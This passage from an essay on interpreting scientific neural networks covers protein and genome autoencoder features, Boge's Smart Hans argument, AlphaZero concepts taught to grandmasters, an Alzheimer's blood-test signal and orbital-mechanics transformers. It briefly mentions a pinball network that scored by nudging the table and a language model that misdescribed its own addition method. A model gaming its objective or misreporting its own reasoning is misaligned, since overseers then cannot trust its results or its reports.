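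In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts, covering up to 143 distinct concepts. Among the model's own neurons, at most 46 per layer had a clear match, covering 15 concepts. A dictionary has many more features than a layer has neurons, so comparing the number of matches exaggerates the dictionary's advantage. Comparing the number of distinct concepts is fairer, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept. As a control, Simon and Zou trained another autoencoder on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Its features matched the annotations less well, so the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned, not on the autoencoder alone.

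Like a probe's accuracy, an F1 score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. Simon and Zou went further by changing the strength of some features to steer the sequences that the model produced, but they did this for only a few examples. The thousands of matches are based on the F1 scores.

Matching can also reveal gaps in the database. If a feature is active at the same motif in many proteins and only one of them lacks the corresponding label, that label may be missing by mistake. In one *InterPLM* case, a feature for the Nudix box, a short pattern typical of one family of enzymes, was strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot listed no such motif, but another database, InterPro, did. This finding helps fill a gap in Swiss-Prot, but it concerns a single protein, and biologists could confirm the motif in InterPro only because they already had the concept of a Nudix box.

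Other features were consistent across proteins but matched no annotation. Simon and Zou had a language model draft descriptions for some of these. Such a feature might reflect biology that nobody has recorded, a mixture of several known things, or an accident of how the autoencoder divided the activations. The F1 score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only measures agreement with concepts already in Swiss-Prot.

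Later papers sometimes overstate earlier claims about new biology. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) credits Adams and colleagues with showing that features can give mechanistic insights "beyond what the original model explicitly learned". This claim is hard to make sense of, since an autoencoder only rewrites the model's activations. Adams and colleagues were more careful in the study itself, *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025). They trained linear probes on the features of ESM-2 to predict how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up, and recovered known sequence patterns that affect these properties. Some features that helped with the predictions had no known function, and the team offered hypotheses about their role for biologists to test.

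Looking for such hypotheses has become much easier. The autoencoder in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* takes its input from layer 60 of a protein model with 6 billion parameters. It represents the 2,560 numbers for each amino acid using a dictionary of 16,384 features, with exactly 64 active at once. The activations for 6.8 billion proteins are public, so a biologist who suspects that a feature is meaningful can look up where else it occurs without running the model, although finding out what those proteins do still takes laboratory work.

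Genome models pose the same problem, with less to guide interpretation. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, points out that people can read neither the inputs nor the outputs of such models. Evo 2, a large model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, predicts the next letter in DNA from all domains of life. Its team trained a sparse autoencoder on it and found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where regulatory proteins bind, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. The model impressively learned these features from raw sequence without labels, but geneticists had already described them all.

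### Why a known answer makes recognition easy

Physics has a simpler example. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, discusses SciNet, a network that Raban Iten and colleagues trained to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. The network has to compress the past positions into three numbers and make its prediction from those. For small swings, the pendulum obeys the equation

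x″ + (b/m)·x′ + (k/m)·x = 0

where x is the position, x′ and x″ are its first and second rates of change, m is the mass, b measures the damping and k measures the force that pulls the pendulum back. After training, one of the three units tracked b, another tracked k, and the third hardly varied.

Iten and colleagues could see this because they plotted the units against b and k. If the two units had stored b + k and b − k instead, the network could have predicted equally well, because b is half the sum of these numbers and k is half their difference. But a plot of either unit against b would have shown scattered points, and someone who had never heard of damping would not have known what to plot. As Boge puts it, reading off the constants was easy only because physicists already knew which variables to use.

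His argument about scientific discovery generalises this point. In a benchmark, researchers already know a great deal about the system before they examine the network. Physicists had written the simulations that produced the data in both collider studies, and in work on protein folding, experiments had already established the structures that the network was predicting. So when a collider network uses an invariant mass, physicists can recognise it. Researchers who use a network to explore unfamiliar data have no list of candidate quantities to check, and the network may be using one that nobody has identified.

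Labels carry part of the scientists' understanding into the training. If physicists label simulated collisions as containing a certain hypothetical particle, and the trained network finds more such events in real data, the theory that suggested the label provides an explanation. Unlabelled data provide no such explanation. For example, physicists can train an autoencoder (here, a network that compresses each collision and then reconstructs it) on ordinary collisions and look for events that it reconstructs badly. In one benchmark, this method found anomalies even when the training data contained a few of them. But the network's output doesn't indicate what unusual feature these events share.

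Physicists would then try to fit the events to an existing proposal for new physics, or check whether they had misunderstood the ordinary collisions. If neither worked, they might need a concept that nobody has. Boge recalls how long it has taken to develop such concepts. Michael Faraday needed two decades to develop his idea of magnetic lines of force. When physicists discovered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, Isidor Rabi asked, "Who ordered that?" Niels Bohr could make sense of experiments on atoms only by assuming that electrons keep to certain orbits, which classical physics did not allow.

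Boge concludes that discovery and understanding could become separated to an unprecedented degree when an unsupervised network used in exploratory research predicts something unexpected that people can understand only after radically changing their concepts. He doesn't claim that this must happen, or that it can't happen under milder conditions. He concedes that physicists might be lucky and find the right idea quickly, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on that.

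Experiments have established the structures of roughly 300,000 proteins, and AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction network, has added predictions for more than 200 million. Boge's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* describes this as a case where prediction has advanced further than understanding, because biologists still want to know why a protein folds the way it does. This is milder than Boge's worst case, in which scientists lack even the terms for an explanation. Biologists already have the concepts of protein chemistry, so they may only lack an account of the mechanism in those terms.

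One might object that science has always had predictions without explanations. In the 1880s, Johannes Rydberg found a formula for the wavelengths λ of light that hydrogen gives off:

1/λ = R·(1/n² − 1/m²)

Here R is a constant, and n and m are whole numbers with m larger than n. For n = 2 and m = 3, the formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Rydberg could not explain why whole numbers appear. Bohr explained it in 1913 with his model of the atom, and later said that the formula had been a major influence on him. Boge also mentions this history, but uses it to argue that it would be nonsense to credit the formula itself with developing concepts.

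Rydberg's formula suggests a more modest role for interpretability. The formula didn't explain hydrogen's spectral lines, but it was short, and its whole numbers gave Bohr something definite to explain. A network with millions of weights that predicted the same lines would have given him much less to work with. Interpretability researchers may be able to help even when they can't name what a network has learned, if they can reduce it to a pattern small enough for a scientist to think about.

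Philosophers who have examined current methods are cautious even about the easier task. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, finds evidence that networks can represent non-trivial relations between concepts, but considers our ability to identify those concepts severely limited. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out general conditions for a network to give people an explanatory understanding of real phenomena. These conditions don't rely on any one philosophical theory of explanation, and he argues that they are hard to satisfy however their details are specified.

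### Features that do the work of a concept

When a network uses the mass of a particle without having been given it explicitly, Boge is reluctant to say that it has the concept of mass. A physicist who has the concept connects it with particles, decay and scattering, and can use it on new kinds of problems. The collider network can only sort events into two classes. He therefore suggests a weaker notion, the functional concept proxy, which is defined relative to a set of tasks. It is anything in the network that plays the same causal role in those tasks as a concept plays in human reasoning, but fails to play that role in some tasks outside the set. He compares it with someone who stands in for a colleague at a meeting and can cast the colleague's vote without taking over the rest of the job.

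The definition is deliberately broad. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", but only because engineers designed it that way. He thinks neural networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody built in.

The evidence for such proxies is fairly direct for the pendulum, but weaker for the collider network that classified Z′ bosons. Boge supposes that someone could, with some effort, find units in that network that track the mass, and that deleting them would probably damage its performance as much as removing the mass from the data did. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody has tested it.

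A proxy for mass corresponds to a concept that people have, but a network might also learn a proxy for something people have no concept of, which would be more troubling. Boge contrasts this possibility with the case of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof until closer analysis showed that he was responding to subtle cues from people around him. Researchers use his name for networks that get the right answers by relying on something irrelevant. For example, a network that outscored people at a pinball video game hardly used the flippers. It moved the ball near a high-scoring switch and then kept nudging the table, which would probably have ended the game on a real machine. In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, the network relies on features that are relevant and hold up on new data, but that no human has the concepts to recognise.

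Research on image recognition suggests that networks can succeed by using regularities that people don't see. Adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda can make a network classify it as a gibbon, although people see no difference. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the fragile patterns networks respond to in such cases can be good predictors across a whole data set. If so, the mistake doesn't show that what the network learned was worthless. Experiments on photographs can't tell us, however, whether the same holds for scientific data or whether any of these regularities would interest a scientist.

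Boge thinks the problem would be smaller if networks had proper concepts, because they might then be able to teach us those concepts. Since he wrote this, researchers have trained models to turn activations into sentences, as the previous section described. These sentences use existing words, so they may help with a familiar idea in an unexpected place, but it's much less clear that they could convey an idea we have no word for. Even on ordinary addition, a language model described a different method from the one it had used.

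### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People often learn concepts from examples before they can define them, so a concept without a name might still be teachable. The program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

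The published version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, because a network's activations can contain a vast number of directions. The team narrowed the search by using AlphaZero's decisions. The program explores possible continuations before it moves, so the team could compare the line of play it chose in a given position with lines it considered and rejected. If a concept explains the choice, the positions along the chosen line should contain more of it.

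Finding a matching direction then becomes a problem in convex optimisation, a kind of problem for which standard algorithms reliably find the best solution. The team looks for a vector v that gives positions on the preferred line a higher score than those on the rejected lines, and that is as sparse as possible. In a simplified example with three units, suppose that three comparisons between preferred and rejected positions give these differences in activation:

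| Comparison | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score with v = (1, 0, 0) | Score with v = (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| second | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| third | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

If every score must be at least 1, both vectors qualify. The method minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, which is 1 for the first vector and 3 for the second, so it chooses the first. In this example, the concept is whatever unit 1 measures. The team can then search for other positions that score highly on the same vector and use them as examples of the concept.

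A vector that passes this test may still be useless, because a network with many units often has some direction that fits a few comparisons by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore also required that another network be able to learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose different moves in the example positions. They trained it to imitate the stronger version on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. If this training helped more than training on unrelated positions, the examples had something in common that the student could learn.

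The second filter tested for novelty. The team collected AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from human games, and found the main directions along which each set varies. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions separately, and counted the concept as novel if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately. Suppose that the activations from human games vary only in units 1 and 2, while those from AlphaZero's games vary in all three units, and that a concept has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8). The directions from human games can reproduce only (0.6, 0, 0), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. The directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce the vector exactly, so the concept counts as novel.

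The filter is an ingenious way to define novelty without asking anyone, but it measures something slightly different from what chess players know. It detects patterns that AlphaZero's network registers less in human games than in its own. A player might understand an idea well but rarely get to use it, because opponents avoid the positions where it matters.

The grandmasters first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations and finally faced new positions based on the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first, though some improved much more than others. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has knowledge that people do not yet have but can grasp.

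Four players are too few to estimate how well the method works, and each saw only a limited number of positions. If a player faces a dozen positions in a round, one more correct answer raises the score by about 8 percentage points. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who looked at AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The players might have learned something general about its style, such as a willingness to give up material for a long-term advantage, rather than the particular concepts. The experiment with the student network was better controlled in this respect because it included training on unrelated positions.

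Nevertheless, this is some of the most direct evidence that people can learn something from a network's activations that was missing from human practice. It also suggests that people can learn concepts they have no name for. But the players gained a skill, and someone who picks better moves after seeing examples may be unable to state the principle behind them. The concept vector isn't a statement of that principle either. By the four tests set out earlier, the result doesn't explain how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because nobody has shown that changing the activations along the vector changes its choices as the concept would predict.

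Chess also has an advantage that most sciences lack. The players could treat AlphaZero's moves as the right answers because the program beats every human player. A biologist who learns to agree with a network has learned something about biology only if the network is right, and the biologist needs evidence from outside the network to establish that.

### A candidate signal for Alzheimer's disease

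The best-known claim of a discovery in biology comes from a blood test. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente built to read these fragments, including their methylation, the small chemical groups attached to the DNA that help control which genes are active. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente added a classifier that combines the model's activations for many fragments into one vector for each region of the genome, then combines those vectors into a single prediction for each person.

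In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the two companies investigated what this classifier relies on. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer, but were less successful with the fragment's position in the genome. This did not show which information mattered for the diagnosis, so the team trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's influence from the slope of the classifier's output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's and nobody had systematically studied fragment length in this disease.

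The team also looked at how the model represents the length of DNA fragments. DNA in a cell wraps around protein spools, and a piece that covers one spool and a short connecting stretch is 167 base pairs long. When the team plotted the activations in three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve with distinctive curvature near 167 base pairs. This evidence is hard to assess because Goodfire describes the curvature there as a minimum in one passage and as a peak in another.

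In the next and most useful step, the team built a small classifier from quantities that anyone can measure, instead of relying on the network. They computed seven statistics of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They then drew 100 random resamples of their training data and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of them. The training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and the test data came from 25 people in another cohort, OPTIMA. The team built other classifiers the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from.

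| Classifier | AUC on the 25 test cases | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| all three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did best of the three on its own, but its interval starts just above 0.5, the score for guessing, and overlaps the other two intervals. With so few people, one unusual case can change the score a lot. For example, if 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, the AUC would be based on 156 pairs. Each person with Alzheimer's would appear in 13 of them, so one such person could move the score by 0.08.

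The classifier did no better than chance on data from people with Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51). Goodfire infers from this that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier that relied on some peculiarity of the Alzheimer's samples would presumably fail on the Parkinson's data too.

Such a peculiarity could easily involve fragment length. When a tube of blood is left standing, cells can break open and release long pieces of DNA, so differences in how clinics handle samples can look like differences between patients. The team guarded against this by ranking the regions within each person. The ranks would stay the same if a procedure lengthened all fragments by the same amount, but a procedure that affected some regions more than others could still mislead the classifier. Goodfire acknowledges the problem. Interpretability can identify what drives a model's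 predictions, but not whether it reflects the disease or the method of data collection.

On its *Life Sciences* page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). "Finding" is too strong for the evidence so far. The test cohort was independent, since its 25 people had not taken part in the training study and doctors had diagnosed them by a different method. But the companies that built and interpreted the model also did the analysis, and they describe it as an early proof of concept. To confirm the result independently, another group would need to measure fragment lengths in new patients and find the same pattern.

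The study also differs from the chess experiment in what was new. Fragment length is an old and simple quantity that cancer researchers already use to look for tumours. From the network, the team learned of a possible connection between fragment length and a disease for which few people had considered it. So they did not face Boge's problem of a missing concept. They could recognise the features because length was among the properties they thought to check.

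The team may not have needed to look inside the network. Once someone has thought of fragment length, the comparison in the table requires only ordinary statistics, and a researcher familiar with the cancer studies could have run it without Pleiades. This resembles the earlier results on sparse autoencoders, where simple methods often did as well once researchers looked for a strong enough comparison. Goodfire claims only that interpretability is a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, which seems right. One could measure many things in a blood sample, and the network gave the team a reason to try fragment length when they had expected something else.

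Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way. If the signal holds up, doctors might be able to use it before anyone understands it. Biologists would still need experiments on cells, rather than on Pleiades, to find out what in the cells of people with Alzheimer's changes the lengths of their DNA fragments.

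## Does a network that predicts well contain the law behind the data?

If fragment length does predict Alzheimer's disease, doctors will have a reliable pattern before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. Astronomers were in a similar position in the early 17th century, when Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Planetary motion is therefore a good test of what a successful network has learned, because we already know the law it could have found.

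Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's gravity gives it an acceleration of 1/r² at distance r. An astronomer records its position every 0.2 units of time. With the sun at (0, 0), the last two recorded positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0).

One way to predict the next entry is to fit a curve to the whole record. The past positions lie on a circle, and the planet moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) along it between entries. Its next position is therefore (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), or (0.980, 0.199). (On an ellipse, one also needs Kepler's rule for how the planet speeds up near the sun.)

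Newton's method needs only the last two entries and the force. If nothing pulled on the planet, it would repeat its last step. The pull adds a correction:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × 0.2²

The acceleration at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), so the next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0.199), which is (0.980, 0.199) again.

The predictions agree, but nothing in the curve-fitting method corresponds to a force or to the sun's mass. If the sun suddenly became twice as heavy, Newton's method would give (0.940, 0.199), but the fitted circle would still give (0.980, 0.199) until the astronomer had seen enough of the new orbit to fit another curve.

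A network can predict orbits in other ways. In *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019), an algorithm learned from simulated orbits of six bodies, including Earth and Jupiter, and then predicted new orbits "without knowing or learning Newton's laws". It learned a function of successive positions that plays the role of a Lagrangian, a quantity physicists use to formulate mechanics without starting from forces. So a network may still contain a law even if researchers find no force inside it.

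### A network with a place for the force

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law of gravitation from NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. The data gave their positions every half hour from 1980 to 2013. (NASA calculates such positions from a physical model fitted to observations, so they already follow the known laws closely.)

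The team used a graph network, which treats each body as a node and each pair of bodies as a connection. It predicts accelerations in three steps:

1. For each of the 465 pairs, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector.
2. One body in the pair receives this vector, and the other receives the same vector with the opposite sign.
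3. The program adds up the vectors that each body receives and divides the total by that body's number.

Step 2 is Newton's third law and step 3 is his second, F = ma. So before training began, the vectors already played the role of forces and the adjustable numbers the role of masses. The team also built in the assumption that only relative positions matter, and rotated the data at random so that the network would not favour any direction. Training still had to determine the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

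The team then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program builds formulas from variables, constants and operations such as multiplication, keeps the more successful ones and varies them. Suppose the force is 1, 0.25 and 0.0625 at distances r of 1, 2 and 4. A constant is the shortest formula, but it fits badly. The formula 1/r gives 0.5 and 0.25 at the two larger distances, both too high. The formula 1/r² fits exactly, so more terms wouldn't make it more accurate. The team's software scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its added complexity.

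The search is slow because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten symbols, there are ten billion strings of length ten. Lemos and colleagues therefore looked for a formula for the small pairwise network, not for the trajectories as a whole. They used 500 of its inputs and outputs. Of more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the highest score was

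F = −G·M1·M2·d / r³

where d is the displacement vector and r is its length. Dividing a vector by the cube of its length leaves a force that falls with the square of the distance, so this is Newton's law.

When the team replaced the pairwise network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. It is a better theory of the solar system because symbolic regression left out the network's mistakes, but for the same reason it isn't, strictly speaking, a faithful explanation of the network. Where the two disagree, the formula usually matches the planets' motion more closely but misdescribes what the network does.

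Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their success depended on these assumptions, and add that nobody can discover a theory without making some. That is reasonable, but someone who had never heard of Newton's mechanics would not have built this network.

### A network trained only to predict positions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) left these assumptions out. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network the bins as arbitrary symbols, like words in a text. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of what you would get by assuming the planet doesn't move.

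To find out what the network had learned, the team used a test they call an inductive-bias probe, which looks at how the network generalises from a few examples, not at its activations. A few examples never determine how to treat new cases, so the way a network generalises from them reveals its assumptions.

In one of their simpler tasks, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left, moves right or stays. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end on the second square, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The team randomly labels each square 0 or 1 and briefly trains the network on some labelled sequences. They then check whether the network gives the same label to new sequences that end on the same square, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer scored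 0.48, although it had learned to predict only legal moves.

For the planets, the equivalent of the square is the state in Newton's mechanics, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team trained copies of the network on 100 small data sets whose answers depended only on this state. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

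The team also trained the network to output the force. When they gave it the correct force for 1% of the planets' positions in our solar system, it predicted the force at the other positions poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems, took five samples of its predictions and used symbolic regression to find a formula for each sample.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
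|---|---|
| Newton's law | m1·m2 / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is probably too strong. They report that all five formulas come from the same trained network, each based on 1,000 of its predictions. Two of the formulas have the form cos(cos(…)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1 and here does not depend on the distance. It seems more likely that no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the search found a different poor fit each time.

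For comparison, the team applied the same procedure to a simple method that predicts the force from the most similar known states, and recovered Newton's law in all five samples. But that method received the masses, while the transformer received only positions. This put the transformer at a disadvantage, because a planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration. For the same reason, Lemos and colleagues got poor estimates for the masses of Mercury and Venus, which have no moons from which to infer them.

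But the disadvantage doesn't explain the whole failure. For our solar system, the team rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass no longer mattered, and the network still did badly. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The best formula for its predictions was m1/e^r, which is still wrong.

A small test of three language models from 2025 also gave mostly poor force predictions, although they could presumably all have stated Newton's law if asked. (Newer models have since replaced them.)

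A network that fails the probe may still have learned something useful. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. On one of the probe's scores, which measures how consistently a network treats the same board, a transformer trained on these moves did no better than an untrained one. But when the team then trained both to identify which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had already learned from Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have learned a summary of the board that is good enough for choosing legal moves but leaves out some details.

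### When the same kind of network learns ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the orbital network's failure to the bins. Neighbouring bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn from the data that they are close together. The team tried to read coordinates from the embeddings of the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, but the best linear formula reached an R² of only 0.86. The network represented positions only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

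Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to cope with small errors in their own earlier predictions. On simplified orbits, these transformers predicted better than ones that used bins. But they represented forces precisely only after the team limited how many past positions they could use.

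| Past positions available | R² for reading the force | R² for reading the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |

When given a long record of positions, the network carried precise information about the ellipse, as Kepler's method would require; when given only two, it carried precise information about the force, as Newton's would. The network with the long record predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Researchers who choose the network that predicts best will therefore choose the one that represents the force less precisely.

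Liu and colleagues call the restriction to two positions a minimal assumption, but it assumes a lot about the physics. In the formula at the start of this section, the next position depends on the last two positions and the acceleration, so a network that predicts well from two positions has to calculate something close to the acceleration. The suns in this experiment also all had the same mass. If their masses had differed, as in the earlier study, two positions would not have been enough to work out how strongly each sun pulls.

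The study used linear probes on activations rather than the inductive-bias probe, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. As with other probes, the results don't show whether the network uses the information, and the team acknowledges that it had to know what to look for. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish between verifying that a network has learned a known concept and discovering an unknown one. So far, the orbital studies have only done the former.

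In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) take the network of Vafa and colleagues as the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that researchers must encourage explanatory structure during training and can't simply extract it afterwards. The experiment with two positions supports this, because changing the set-up changed which quantities the network represented precisely. But the network with the long record had also learned something compact. An ellipse describes every orbit in the data with a few numbers, though it doesn't explain why the planet follows it.

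### Patterns in a network trained on atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, studied a less tidy case, in which physicists have a good formula but no complete theory. They trained networks to predict measured properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, above all the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. The networks received the number of protons Z and the number of neutrons N as arbitrary symbols, as in the adding network, and the team built in no nuclear physics.

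A formula from 1935 treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. With A = N + Z, the binding energy is

E = aV·A − aS·A^(2/3) − aC·(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − aA·(N − Z)²/A + δ

The terms stand for the drop's volume, its surface, the repulsion between protons, the imbalance between neutrons and protons, and pairing. The pairing term δ depends on whether N and Z are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs. For iron with 26 protons and 30 neutrons, common textbook values for the constants give, in millions of electronvolts,

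882.0 − 260.5 − 120.8 − 6.8 + 1.5 = 495.4

The measured value is about 492.3.

The team examined the networks' principal components, the directions along which the activations in a layer vary most. When they kept a small number of these and set the rest to zero, the networks were still nearly as accurate. They then compared the patterns with known physics.

| Pattern in the network | Known physics | Evidence |
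|---|---|---|
| embeddings of the numbers lie in order along a spiral | energy grows with the size of the nucleus | stretching the spiral shifted the predicted energies by a constant |
| embeddings of even and odd numbers lie apart | pairing | the gap was larger in networks that did better on unseen nuclei |
| a component of the last hidden layer rises with N and Z | volume term | similar pattern across nuclei |
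| a component alternates between even and odd | pairing term | similar pattern across nuclei |
| a component has a staircase shape | nuclear shells | similar pattern across nuclei |

The spiral test is the most convincing evidence because it was an intervention. The similarity scores are weaker evidence. The volume term is by far the largest in the formula, as the iron example shows, so any network that predicts binding energies well needs something that grows with the size of the nucleus. The staircase component is more interesting because no term in the 1935 formula has that shape. It resembles a correction from the later shell theory, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. A sharper test would be to remove this component and see whether the predictions get worse mainly near the magic numbers.

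Principal components can also show waves when the data contain none, so the spirals could be artefacts. Kitouni and colleagues argue that their patterns differ from the usual artefacts. In the main text they report "hints" of the shell theory, which fits the evidence better than their closing statement that the machine has learned it.

They also used symbolic regression on the activations of the last hidden layer. The resulting formula was more accurate than the one from 1935 but harder to interpret. A direct search on the measured energies did less well, so the network helped, but without built-in physics they did not get a formula as simple as Newton's.

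### Do parts of a network stand for parts of the world?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns against confusing two meanings of "representation". AI researchers usually mean patterns of activations that the network uses, which is how the earlier sections use the word. Philosophers of science mean that a model stands for something in the world, its target. Duede accepts that a whole network represents its target in the second sense, because scientists use its inputs and outputs to stand for measured quantities. But he sees no general reason to believe that its units, layers or weights stand for parts of the target.

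He compares networks to highly idealised models. Some models of flowing liquids, for example, consist of points that move on a grid according to simple rules. They reproduce the overall flow, although water contains no such grid. In a linear regression, by contrast, almost every variable stands for something definite.

Duede rejects several arguments for a closer match between networks and the world. One is that each layer combines simple concepts from the previous layer into more abstract ones. For example, researchers trained a network to predict the energy of chemical compounds and found that its first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that the layers combine mathematical functions, and that calling these functions chemical concepts assumes what the researchers needed to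 show.

The network of Lemos and colleagues has adjustable numbers that clearly stand for the masses of bodies in the solar system, and after the second fit most of them were close to the true values. But the team designed the numbers to stand for masses, so this result is no reason to expect that parts of an ordinary network also stand for parts of the solar system.

The transformers trained on orbits support Duede more strongly. Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions almost perfectly, yet their tests found no sign of Newton's state or force in it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the number of past positions the network received affected whether they could read the force from it precisely. We therefore can't tell from good predictions alone whether some part of a network represents a force.

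The nuclear study is harder to reconcile with general scepticism about the meaning of a network's parts. Nobody assigned a meaning to the spiral or to the gap between even and odd numbers, but both correspond to known physics. Duede also argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, the meaning of any part is probably arbitrary. This follows only if the parts are single units. In the earlier example of two units that hold three features, one direction stands for feature B even though neither unit does.

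Even so, the patterns that Kitouni and colleagues found match terms in a formula that models the nucleus as a drop of liquid, which it is not. The pairing pattern is the best candidate for one that represents something in the nucleus, because protons and neutrons do form pairs. Duede is right that there is no general reason to expect what a network learns to correspond to things in the world, but researchers can still establish such correspondences case by case.

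### If the explanation is a list of local rules

Vafa and colleagues suspect that their networks rely on many rules of thumb that each work only for certain tasks or inputs. They cite two 2024 studies, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* and *Arithmetic without algorithms*, that looked inside networks and found something similar. Suppose this is correct and someone works out all the rules.

For example, suppose a network has to give the sun's pull at distances between 1 and 2. If it has one hidden layer of units that compute max(z, 0), its output consists of straight pieces. Suppose training produces three of them:

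- up to 1.25: pull = 1 − 1.44 × (r − 1)
- from 1.25 to 1.5: pull = 0.64 − 0.78 × (r − 1.25)
- above 1.5: pull = 0.445 − 0.39 × (r − 1.5)

| Distance | Newton's law | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.14 |

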